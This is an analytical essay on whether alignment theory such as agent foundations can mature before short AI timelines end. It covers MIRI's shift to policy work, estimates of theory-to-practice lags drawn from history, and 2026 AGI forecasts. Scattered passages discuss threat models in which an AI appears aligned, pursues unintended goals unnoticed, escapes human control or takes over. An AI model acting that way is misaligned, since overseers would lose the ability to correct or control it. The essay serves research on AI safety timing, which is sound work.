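# Whether alignment theory begun now can be ready in time: long theory-to-practice lags and short AI timelines

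## The argument and what it assumes

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. People can check a weak system's outputs and correct its mistakes. But a system that plans better than its overseers might pursue a goal nobody meant to give it, and the overseers might not notice. Much alignment research consists of experiments on existing models. Alignment theory is conceptual and mathematical work on what it would mean for a system to be aligned and why its good behaviour should last as it becomes more capable.

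Agent foundations is the branch of alignment theory that seeks a general mathematical account of agents, goals and reasoning. One of its abstract problems is that the standard mathematics of learning assumes the truth is among the hypotheses a learner starts with, but an AI system is a small part of the world it has to learn about and cannot hold a complete description of that world in memory. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed a framework called infra-Bayesianism to try to describe sound reasoning for such a learner.

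An AI timeline is a probability distribution over when AI will reach a stated level of capability. For example, a forecaster might give a 25% chance that AI reaches that level by the end of 2030 and a 50% chance that it does so by the end of 2036. Timelines are often for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do, and sometimes for superintelligence, a system far better at that work than any person. Forecasts for the two can differ by years.

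### The case for starting early

*From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013), by Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described how a question matures from philosophy through mathematics to engineering. His example was causality. For centuries philosophers asked how anyone can learn what causes what, and slowly made ideas such as probability and correlation more precise. In the 1990s the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that one can sometimes infer causes from data without running an experiment. Engineers then wrote software that makes such inferences in seconds. Muehlhauser placed every sub-problem of "Friendly AI", the older name for alignment, somewhere on this path.

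Muehlhauser wrote that people are fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering, but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving something out. For example, some sophisticated thinkers had seen a complete theory of learning from experience in Solomonoff induction, a mathematical recipe for prediction that weighs every computable hypothesis and favours the simple ones. Muehlhauser held that engineers had approximated it only for very limited uses, and that it leaves part of the problem unsolved. He thought a gap like that could be fatal in the first AGI able to improve itself, which is why he borrowed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase "philosophy with a deadline".

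If theory, the first stage, is the slow one, and the deadline depends on how fast other people's engineering advances, theorists have to begin long before anyone needs their results.

How early the theory must begin depends on the lag, the calendar time from the start of a line of theory to its first use in engineering practice. The length of the lag depends heavily on which start is chosen. For causality, it was centuries if counted from the first philosophers, but at most about two decades if counted from Pearl's mathematics, since the software already existed when Muehlhauser wrote. Earlier work that counts towards the lag gives later theorists a head start, and one who joins agent foundations in 2026 inherits more than ten years of it.

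### The reversed argument

The deadline is the last date at which a theoretical result could still affect the AI systems that matter. It can fall before those systems are running, because developers need time to build the result in. The latest useful starting date is the deadline minus the lag. If the lag is thirty years and the deadline is 2060, theorists must begin by 2030, and the long lag is a reason to hurry. If the deadline is instead 2035, they should have begun by 2005, and theory started from scratch in 2026 would be ready 21 years too late.

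Muehlhauser's essay already hinted at the reversed argument in a footnote, which quoted the philosopher Peter Ludlow's worry that technology was about to leave philosophy behind. The full argument has five premises.

1. Alignment theory of this kind has a long lag.
2. The deadline is nearer than the end of that lag.
3. Nothing will shorten the lag enough to change this.
4. Theory that arrives after the deadline has little value.
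5. Other work pays off sooner.

From these it follows that people who want to reduce the risk from AI should put their time and money into the other work.

Premise 1 can be tested against history, by looking at how long earlier theories took to reach engineering practice. Testing premise 2 requires an estimate of the time left, including any time that governments or companies gain by slowing AI development. Both the lag and the time left are uncertain, so the next step is to calculate the chance that alignment theory is ready in time.

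Premise 3 has two parts. Extra researchers help with parallel work, which many people or AI systems can divide up and do at once, but they do little for serial work, whose steps must be done in order. AI might speed up both kinds, and the speed-up factor is how many times faster a given piece of research goes with AI than without it. The best guide to this factor is what AI systems have done for theoretical research so far.

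Premise 4 would be false if theorists could make a good handoff, giving an unfinished line of theory to AI systems to continue. Vladimir Nesov takes this position in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025). He grants that human effort alone could not make some research practical for decades, but he would still give it priority because AI could take it over. A narrower goal for theory could also weaken both premises 4 and 5. Theorists who seek a guarantee for one kind of system, instead of a general account of agency, may finish something in time, and theory would then be among the work that produces results sooner.

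The argument is about timing, so a person can accept all five premises and still believe that agent foundations is correct, well done and valuable in itself. She might even expect an aligned superintelligence to be built on it one day, yet decline to fund it in 2026. Defending the quality of the theory therefore doesn't answer her objection. Premise 5 also makes the argument comparative, because a short deadline that undermines every approach equally gives no reason to switch from theory to something else.

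### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI named agent foundations and was for years the main place where that research was done, but it later stopped the work, partly for lack of time. This history is why people usually have MIRI in mind when they discuss the argument.

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, under another name, to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI. By about 2003 he had stopped assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality, and the institute turned to alignment. From 2013 its main research was agent foundations. By MIRI's account, its leaders first became seriously worried about time in 2017, when they looked at the funding and progress of AI projects and came to think that smarter-than-human AI might be fairly near. They started a second programme alongside the mathematical work, with more emphasis on engineering, and kept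 most of its results private.

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (December 2020), Nate Soares, then executive director, wrote that he had hoped the new programme would find a practical way to build AI that could be aligned, without starting from gradient descent. Current AI depends on this method, which adjusts a neural network in many small steps. He said the programme had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory.

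Soares's phrase "largely failed" referred to the 2017 programme, not to agent foundations. Work on agent foundations continued, and in the same update MIRI listed among its most interesting public work of the year both infra-Bayesianism and Cartesian frames, which is Scott Garrabrant's model of how to separate an agent from its surroundings. In 2021 and 2022 MIRI supported the agent foundations team at a small, constant size and did not try to expand it.

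In the autumn of 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when they expected AGI, using the definition from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6, which put AGI in about 2032 or 2038. Most answers were under ten years, but one of 52 years pulled up the mean. The figures reflect disagreement between researchers but not each researcher's own uncertainty, so they are not a complete forecast. If the median is right, theory begun in 2013 would have nineteen years to mature before AGI, compared with nine for theory begun at the time of the poll.

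MIRI published the poll in a footnote to its early 2024 strategy update, in which its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, put policy and public communication ahead of research. He explained that MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. He also said that the public and policymakers were more willing to listen than MIRI had expected. In *April 2024 Newsletter*, Stewart (2024) wrote that the new hope lay in agreements between governments to halt frontier AI development for a very long time.

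Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, dissented in another footnote to the strategy update. She thought research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term, and she wanted to draw on experience from agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks that regulators could use.

MIRI's agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) wrote in its newsletter that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set the team up, had grown steadily more pessimistic about such work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". Management had considered giving the team a new focus or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both. Abram Demski (2024), a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated the team and that more than a month later he had neither a job nor funding.

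MIRI has kept to this course. Its Technical Governance Team works on treaty designs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances while leaving existing safe applications available. Money is no longer a tight constraint, since MIRI has roughly tripled its reserves, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). In autumn 2026 MIRI was publishing work on policy and public communication, including a memo on Chinese statements about AI governance and a news channel called AI StopWatch.

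In December 2025 MIRI still supported "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research". Duleba (2026), in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform*, says MIRI keeps this work because nobody there wants to halt AI for ever, so somebody will have to find a technical solution. Duleba built up MIRI's communications team, left early in 2026, and now works full time on alignment theory.

### Slow progress or too little time

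MIRI's statements give two reasons, the time left before AGI and the difficulty of the problem, and only the first directly supports the reversed argument. In 2020 Soares combined them, saying that the work was moving too slowly given how far off AGI might be and how hard he thought the problem was. A research programme misses the deadline when *rT* < *W*, where *r* is its useful progress per year, *T* the years left and *W* the total work required. Halving *T* has the same effect on this condition as doubling *W*, so outsiders can't tell from a decision to stop which term led to it.

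Yudkowsky's stated reasons for pessimism concern *W* and *r* at least as much as *T*. In September 2021 he answered questions from a group of mostly anonymous researchers, and MIRI published the transcript as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. He did consider time when he compared the alignment ability the field would gain over the next N years with the AGI that would arrive after N years, and he expected the result to be "everybody dying very quickly". But when asked whether his outlook was grim for technical or social reasons, he answered "Technical difficulties." When a participant defended the value of solving many small problems, he replied that the participant probably had "longer timelines and a smaller estimate of total alignment difficulty" than he did. He also thought more money would not obviously help, because it mostly produced more low-quality work.

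These remarks are about alignment research as a whole. His narrower judgement, that agent foundations in particular will come too late, is public through other people's reports, including the June 2024 newsletter.

Other evidence also suggests that lack of time was not the only reason MIRI dropped its agent foundations research. According to a note in the 2024 strategy update, Soares and Yudkowsky both believe that humanity should enhance human intelligence before attempting technical alignment. Ten extra years would hardly bring someone with that view back to agent foundations. Readers of the June newsletter asked why MIRI would campaign for a halt but drop the research that a halt is meant to make time for. A MIRI staff member answered that the leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular. The same person wrote that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research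 and added, as a personal view, that the existence of agent foundations was a net good.

MIRI's withdrawal is weaker evidence for premises 1 and 2 than it looks, because it reflects the judgement of well-informed people that progress was poor and the problem enormous. A funder who disagrees with them about either can accept their timelines and still reach a different decision. One reader of the strategy update estimated that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever formed an original line of attack on alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, so their record is thin evidence that the problem is out of reach. He also argued that conceptual progress tends to look absent until it comes suddenly, as it did with Einstein in 1905, and thought a solution within ten years possible. But such examples are famous successes picked with hindsight, and a sudden insight shortens only the step from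 philosophy to mathematics, after which the engineering still has to be done.

### Manheim's reply on timing

In 2023, David Manheim, a researcher who defends mathematical work on AI safety, addressed the reversed argument. He understood Yudkowsky to have said that timelines had become too short for agent foundations to have a significant impact, and called that conclusion premature.

He first argued that timelines are uncertain, and that people who despair because safety must be solved within years also assume, without saying so, that policy will fail to buy more time. If policy succeeds or progress slows, slow theoretical work could still be ready in time. He added that short timelines make every approach less likely to succeed. That is true, but a short deadline hurts work with a thirty-year lag far more than work with a two-year lag, so the point defends theory less well than it seems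 to.

The stronger argument is that agent foundations research has until the arrival of superintelligence, rather than AGI, to be ready. Manheim thought that human oversight, limited deployment and regulation might keep AGI in check for a while, optimistically for a decade or two. Those measures would not hold against superintelligence, for which he expected theory to be indispensable. On this view, a poll like MIRI's measures the wrong interval. The amount of extra time depends on how quickly superintelligence follows AGI, and the gap could be short if AI systems take over AI research.

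He also doubted that theory takes resources away from more urgent work. He argued that safety research on language models was no longer badly short of money, and that the people best suited to the mathematics were less suited to machine learning. This bears on premise 5 because a mathematician who leaves agent foundations may not be good at any work that would produce results sooner.

Manheim disputed premise 4, arguing that foundational research helps indirectly, by identifying problems that experimenters study years later. When readers asked for examples, he cited work on goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system pursues a different goal once circumstances change. He traced that work to earlier thinking about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. One critic was unconvinced, because the earlier thinking had been conceptual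 and hardly mathematical. Manheim replied that the label mattered little to him. The distinction is still relevant to a funder, who has to decide whether to pay for theorems or for clear essays.

He largely conceded the point about the lag. He wrote that investment in agent foundations was unlikely to lead directly to safety within a few years, and that it would be foolish to neglect work critical to the coming decade in order to pursue it.

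## Estimating the lag from the historical record

The reversed argument needs an estimate of the lag, and people usually take one from a famous case. Depending on which case they choose, they can defend almost any lag between seven years and ninety. George Boole published his algebra of logic in 1847, and ninety years later Claude Shannon showed that it describes electrical switching circuits. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium nucleus in 1938, and the United States exploded an atomic bomb in 1945.

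A sounder method is to choose a group of ideas without regard to how they turned out, fix the start and end points in advance, and follow every idea in the group, including those that led nowhere. The existing studies of software, patents and economic productivity use parts of this method, but they measure the lag to very different end points.

### Software technologies up to 1985

Samuel Redwine and William Riddle (1985) made one of the first attempts to estimate this lag, when the US Department of Defense worried that new software techniques were reaching its projects too slowly. They compared fourteen case studies, mostly of ideas from the 1960s and 1970s. Pfleeger's *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering* (1999) reports that the technologies took an average of 17 years to go from concept formulation to being ready for popularization, with a range of 11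 to 23 years.

Locklear (2019) explains these stages in *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security*. Concept formulation begins with a key idea or a clear statement of the problem. Researchers then discuss the idea informally and publish solutions to parts of the problem. Popularization begins when a technology is commercially available or in widespread use, and its milestones are adoption by 40% and then 70% of the community. Locklear measures the 23-year case from basic research, an earlier stage, which would make the lag from concept formulation shorter than 23 years. Pfleeger's starting point seems more likely to be correct, because Locklear also says that Redwine and Riddle compared times from concept formulation onwards.

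Part of the 17 years was spent on packaging, training and persuasion. Once a technology worked, it took another 7.5 years on average to become widely available, so a usable version existed about 9.5 years after the concept was formulated. Only a few AI developers would need to adopt alignment theory, so 9.5 years is a better guide to its lag than 17.

The sample is small, and by 1985 only six of its fourteen technologies had reached popularization, among them compilers, structured programming and Unix, so the full lags of the other eight were still unknown. One of the eight was formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. It is probably the technology in the sample closest to alignment theory. Tony Hoare published his logic for such proofs in 1969. In 1998, 29 years later, Paris opened a driverless Métro line whose engineers had proved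 parts of the safety software correct.

Redwine and Riddle admitted they had too few cases to identify a normal time. They also thought it difficult, if not impossible, to predict one technology's timeline from those of others. Pfleeger added that their definition of "technology" was imprecise. It let them put an Air Force regulation in the same sample as an operating system.

### From papers to patents

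Patents allow far larger samples, because they cite the earlier work an invention draws on. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones (2017) linked nearly 5 million US patents from 1976 to 2015 with 32 million scientific papers from 1945 to 2013. They gave a paper a distance of 1 if a patent cited it directly, 2 if a patent cited another paper that cited it, and so on. *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (Madhusoodanan 2017) reports that an average of about 6 years separated a patent application from the papers it cited directly, and that the indirect links typically formed within 20 years. Jones concluded that science yields practical benefits in a couple of decades, which he considered quick.

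Patents were less likely to cite mathematics directly than any other field, although they had substantial indirect links to it. A theorem tends to reach an invention through papers in other fields, and each step takes time. The 20-year figure therefore suits alignment theory better than the 6-year one.

Ahmadpoor and Jones also found that 80% of papers with at least one citation had some path to a later patent. This is a generous standard of usefulness, since a long enough chain of citations can connect very different work. Even a direct citation doesn't prove that the inventor needed the paper. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points out that patent data alone can't settle whether the invention would have been possible without the science.

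Studies of single fields give somewhat longer direct lags. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (2023) found a mean lag of 10.5 years, with a standard deviation of 6.8, between patents and the papers they cite from four leading venues for research on human–computer interaction. The lag grew over time, but some of that growth may only reflect the field's youth. The field had few conferences of its own before the early 1980s, so a patent issued in 1995 had hardly any thirty-year-old papers to cite. The lag also depended on who chose the references, averaging 11.8 years for papers cited by inventors and 6 for those added by patent examiners.

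*Tracing the Linkages Between Scientific Research and Energy Innovations* (Perrons, Jaffe and Le, 2020) matched energy patent applications from 1970 to 2015 with more than 18,000 scholarly works. In the most recent decade, the mean lag was about 8 years for clean energy and about 11 for "dirty" technologies. The clean-energy lag had risen from about 5 years in the 1980s, despite many calls for faster innovation. Only 2.8% of the patents had a traceable scholarly reference, so these lags apply to the part of the industry closest to science.

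Biomedical evidence suggests that the most basic and original work does not wait longest for an application. *Technological impact of biomedical research* (2020) reports that clinical papers took 10.5 years to receive their first patent citation, while basic science papers took less time, and that novel papers were faster than less novel ones. The comparison leaves out every paper that no patent cited, so it is some evidence that basic research can be applied quickly when it succeeds, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

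### From research to productivity

Economists have measured the lag without patents, as the delay between research and its effect on output. Adams (1990), in *Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth*, built measures of accumulated academic research and tested how well they explained productivity in manufacturing industries. The effect appeared after roughly 20 years. It took about 10 years for "academic technology" (the more applied fields) and about 30 for academic science that reached an industry through other industries.

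Adams concluded that when interest rates rise, funding shifts from basic research toward development, because investors give less weight to returns that come late. A funder who expects AGI soon has a similar reason to prefer work with early results. Adams's estimate is weaker than its influence suggests, since the data are several decades old and the statistical methods are out of date, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* notes.

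Agricultural economists find even longer lags. *Slow Magic* (Alston, Pardey and colleagues, 2023) argues that many studies of industrial research assume lags that are too short, because they overlook the years of work before a technology exists and the years users take to adopt it. *R&D lags in economic models* (Wang, Alston and Pardey, 2025) uses long-run data for US agriculture and prefers a model that spreads the effect of each year's research over 50 years, rejecting the shorter-lag models commonly used for other industries.

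The benefits of farm research are spread over 50 years, so the first may reach farmers much sooner than that. Farming may also be slower than software, since breeders depend on growing seasons and a new crop has to spread over many farms. Even with the long lag, the research was a good investment, with a benefit that Wang and colleagues put at 18 times its cost. But farmers could still use a result that arrived ten years late, which, according to premise 4, is not true of alignment theory.

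### Which way the errors run

None of these studies measures the time until engineers can rely on a theory for safety. A patent examiner checks whether an invention is new and useful, and Perrons and colleagues warn that some patents have no fully working device behind them. Productivity figures show an industry's average gain from many research ideas combined. A method can also become popular before there is good evidence for it. Pfleeger mentions that the British Ministry of Defence insisted on formal methods for safety-critical software when there was little evidence of how much they helped.

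For alignment theory, the right endpoint is when developers have built a result into a powerful system and have good reason to think that the result's guarantee holds. This probably comes later than a first patent or prototype would, but it could come well before most of an industry has adopted the idea.

The most serious bias is that failed theories are missing from the record, which makes the lags look too short. *Interdisciplinary research and technological impact* (2020) helps here because it counts all the papers in a field, cited or not. In biochemistry and molecular biology, patents had cited 5.6% of papers within five years of publication and 18.3% within fifteen. Nearly a third of the papers cited within fifteen years were therefore cited in the first five, but patents had still not cited more than four in five of all papers after fifteen years, and will never cite many of them.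 An average lag calculated only from the successes leaves these papers out, so any calculation of whether theory will be ready in time needs a separate figure for the chance that it succeeds at all.

Short observation periods also push the estimate down. *Linking Science and Industry* (2025) follows papers for ten years and says that this may be too short for fields with long delays. It also mentions a lag of only three to four years in nanotechnology, so a ten-year window can be long enough for one field and too short for another. All the patent studies count from publication, which leaves out the years a researcher spent getting to the result.

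Slow commercial adoption has the opposite effect and makes the historical record overstate the lag for urgent work. The extreme case is *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, which assumes a lag of 74 years, with 20 from science to the most advanced technology and 54 for that technology to spread around the world. The last 54 years are irrelevant if a handful of AI companies are the only users who matter. Those companies could still be slow to adopt new methods. The obstacles Locklear lists are high costs, the time an idea takes to spread within an organization, and the reluctance of skilled people to change a process that works for them. But she also reports that adoption is almost instantaneous when there is an obvious and crucial need.

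The choice of dates can change the result more than any of these biases. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measures the lag until one paper cites another, so its most frequent lag for science passing between universities and firms is only about three years. Adams measured the lag until an effect on productivity and got 20 years. The start date is just as flexible. The roboticist Rodney Brooks traces neural networks to the first computational models of neurons, which appeared in 1943. American banks were using neural networks to read cheques by the mid-1990s, about fifty years later. But the method used to train those networks became widely known in 1986, and counting from then gives a lag of about ten years.

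### Differential privacy

One well-documented theory shows how large these differences are in practice. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing statistics about a group without exposing any of its members. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith published the definition in 2006. Take two databases, *D* and *D′*, that differ in one person's record, and a method *M* that adds some randomness before it publishes a result. The method meets the standard if, for every set *S* of possible results,

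Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

When ε is small, the two probabilities are nearly equal, so a reader of the results learns almost nothing about whether that person's record was there or what it contained. The same paper showed how to meet the standard. The publisher works out the most that one person's record could change the true answer, divides this by ε, and adds random noise of about that size. One person's record can change a simple count by at most 1, so the noise is about 1/ε.

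In 2008 the US Census Bureau applied a variant of differential privacy to OnTheMap, a web tool that shows where people live in relation to their jobs. In 2014 Google described RAPPOR, which the Chrome browser used to add noise to reports about users' settings before sending them. The bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. In August 2021 it published the first detailed tables made this way, which states use to redraw electoral districts.

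The definition also had precursors. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a database should reveal nothing about a person that one couldn't learn without it. Dwork later showed that no useful database can meet this goal. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Nissim proved that an attacker can reconstruct most of a database if it answers too many questions too accurately.

| Start of the clock | OnTheMap (2008) | RAPPOR (2014) | 2020 census tables (2021) |
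|---|---|---|---|
| Dalenius's goal (1977) | 31 years | 37 years | 44 years |
| Reconstruction theorem (2003) | 5 years | 11 years | 18 years |
| Definition (2006) | 2 years | 8 years | 15 years |

The lag from the 2006 definition is 2, 8 or 15 years, depending on which use you count. The census is the best comparison for alignment, because it was a large and complicated system in which mistakes had serious consequences. But some of those 15 years went to waiting for the next census, because the United States holds a full census only once a decade and 2010 came too soon after the definition.

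The census also shows how a guarantee can weaken when it is put into practice. The bureau set ε at 17.14 for the tables about people to keep them accurate enough. At that value, the inequality allows a result to be about 28 million times as likely with one version of a person's record as with another. An actual attacker would probably get nowhere near this worst case, and the noise makes reconstruction harder. But the theorem alone guarantees very little at that setting, so most of the confidence has to come from tests and further argument. The census would still count as a success for the theory in a study of adoption.

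The definition of differential privacy came with a simple way to satisfy it, so engineers had something to build at once. Much of agent foundations is still a search for the right definitions, which makes it more like privacy research in 1977 or 2003 than in 2006.

### Nuclear fission and urgency

Fission is the usual example of how short a lag can be when people are desperate. Hahn and Strassmann found evidence for it in December 1938, and other laboratories confirmed it within weeks. Enrico Fermi's group achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942. The first bomb test followed in July 1945, six and a half years after the discovery. By then the Manhattan Project had cost about two billion dollars and employed some 130,000 people at its peak.

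Much of that time was spent building factories to enrich uranium and produce plutonium. Alignment theory is easier to put into practice in this respect, because software doesn't require such factories and a developer can install it in a day.

In other respects the physicists were better placed. They had four decades of nuclear physics to build on, and their discovery came from an experiment that others could repeat at once. They also knew that each fission had to cause, on average, more than one further fission for a chain reaction to grow, and they could measure this number in small assemblies before they built a large one. Alignment researchers have no agreed quantity that tells them how close they are. The bomb's designers could also have recovered from a failed test, though they would have lost time and material. If a highly capable AI system only appears to be aligned, its developers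 may not find out until they can no longer correct it.

The bomb also only had to work once. Safe, lasting use of the same physics took much longer. The first nuclear power station to supply an electricity grid, at Obninsk in the Soviet Union, opened in 1954, more than fifteen years after the discovery of fission. Engineers were still learning how reactors fail from the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986.

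Fission is also famous because it worked. Governments began funding fusion power research in the early 1950s, with plenty of ambition and some of the scientists who had worked on fission, but no fusion plant supplies a grid yet. Urgency and money can remove delays in construction and adoption, but they help less when nobody knows how to solve the central problem.

### A defensible range

For a line of theory that eventually succeeds, a reasonable estimate of the lag is 10 to 30 years, with a middle value of 17 to 20. The lag runs from a clear mathematical statement of the problem to the first serious engineering use.

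The lower end comes from the 9.5 years Redwine and Riddle's software technologies needed to become usable, and from the 10 years Adams found for applied academic fields. Direct patent lags of 6 to 11 years are consistent with that lower end, since a patent usually comes before a product that people depend on. The upper end matches Adams's 30 years for science that travels through other industries, and the 29 years from Hoare's logic to the Paris Métro. Redwine and Riddle's mean of 17 years, Adams's general figure of 20 and Ahmadpoor and Jones's 20 for indirect links fall in the middle. Brooks similarly thinks, from experience, that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations, and longer if one hard step holds everything up.

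Lags can fall outside this range, and those of OnTheMap, RAPPOR and the atomic bomb were all shorter. A successful theory has perhaps a one in five chance of taking less than 10 years and the same chance of taking more than 30, but these odds are a judgement and don't come from a dataset.

The agreement among the middle estimates is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the studies measure different things. An average that includes years of marketing and one that leaves out years of preparation can both be about 17 years without confirming each other. The software cases are more than forty years old, and none of the large samples consists of mathematical theory. An AI company that employs its own theorists might apply a result faster than any of these industries did.

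The start date is the hardest part of the estimate to settle for agent foundations. MIRI made the field its main research in 2013 and published statements of its open problems over the next few years. This could count as concept formulation by Redwine and Riddle's criteria, and their average of 17 years would then end in 2030. A stricter reader would start counting only when researchers agree on what a solution has to prove, which has not happened yet for most of the field.

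## Estimating how much time is left

Whether 2030 would be soon enough for agent foundations depends on when it becomes too late for new theory to have any influence. Forecasters publish dates for AGI or some narrower capability, but rarely for this deadline, so readers have to work out which of those events would mark it.

### Which event sets the deadline

The earliest candidate for the deadline is when AI takes over programming. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, defines this in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* as the point when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. People would still direct the research then and could still add a new safety method to the next system, so this date is too early.

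A later candidate is AI that does AI research without people. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call this a Superhuman AI Researcher in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also from the AI Futures Project. It arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. From then on, AI systems could design their own successors, and the remaining milestones might pass within months. Theory could still have an influence if the AI researchers used it, but people would have little time left to add to it.

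The deadline has certainly passed once people can no longer correct the AI, because nobody could then replace it with a better one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), calls this the point of no return and lists it separately from a visible AI takeover. The philosopher Toby Ord forecasts something close to it, transformative AI, by which he means systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that at least double the pace of scientific progress. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he called this "the deadline for alignment".

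Developers settle the design of an AI system before it exists. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (*The Indian Express*, 2026), Anthropic had three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. A better training method found in November would have come too late for all three.

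A result that changes only how developers train a model might therefore need to reach them six months to a year before the model matters. A result that calls for a different kind of AI has to arrive much earlier. Leading systems still use the transformer, a neural network design from 2017, and any replacement would have to catch up with nine years of work on it. Much of the work in agent foundations could be subject to this earlier deadline, since its theorists don't assume AI will be built as it is now.

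Forecasts by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project show how much an estimate can depend on the event chosen. In the spring and summer of 2026, his median was mid-2028 for automated programming, about the end of 2028 for automated research, and 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task, a spread of about two years. The spread could be far larger on Ord's view, because he thinks a superintelligent system might start out like a brilliant graduate with no work experience. He told Wiblin that such a system could take another six months to 20 years to reach senior-level performance, depending on the job. But an AI system might escape human control without being able to run a large company, so theorists shouldn't count on that delay.

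Time for adoption also has to be subtracted from the forecast date. The lag of 10 to 30 years already includes the time to the first serious engineering use, so this adjustment covers only the time between that use and the training of the system that matters, including tests that the method works at that scale. A year is a fairly optimistic allowance for a change to software at a handful of companies. With that allowance, the deadline is 2037 if AI that people can't correct arrives in 2038, and the end of 2026 if it arrives at the end of 2027.

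### Current forecasts

The shortest prominent forecasts became much shorter in November 2026. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo revised this to 75% in July. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines, and Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By 10 November, all the forecasters behind the new update expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Lifland's median for automated research had moved from about 2030 to 2027.

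Lifland and colleagues' main reason was a study by METR. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance by November. Extrapolating simple trend lines gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and their full model, restricted to runs that matched the 1.7 figure, gave a median of February 2027.

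These dates agree partly because most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, much of which had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but accepting that the redactions made them harder to check. The forecasters published quickly and allowed for modelling errors, but doubted that any would undermine the main conclusion.

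Other well-informed people read the evidence differently. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months.

The technology writer Ramez Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear right answers. He cites OpenAI's internal data on the length of real research tasks that its AI completes 80% of the time. Between June and October, that length grew far more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or the benchmark trend predicted. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which he says has published less detail. His evidence and METR's therefore come mostly from different companies,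 and both could be right.

Some forecasts are much later. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median forecast for the full automation of remote work is 2045. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, asked thousands of AI researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047, but the middle 80% of its probability ranged from years to centuries away.

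Group forecasts can also change quickly. The surveyed researchers expected a wait about 30% shorter than the same survey had found a year earlier. According to Ord, the average Metaculus forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years.

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI does AI research without people | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
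| Ord, March 2026 | AI could take over the world and doubles the pace of progress | Median 2038 |
| Erdil, cited by Ord in March 2026 | AI fully automates remote work | Median 2045 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Median 2047 |

### Why the dates can't be averaged

The forecasts differ partly because they define their events differently. An AI system could become impossible to correct while it was still worse than people at plumbing or at a few office jobs. Erdil's date and the AI Impacts date therefore probably fall later than the deadline for alignment, even if both are right for the events they describe.

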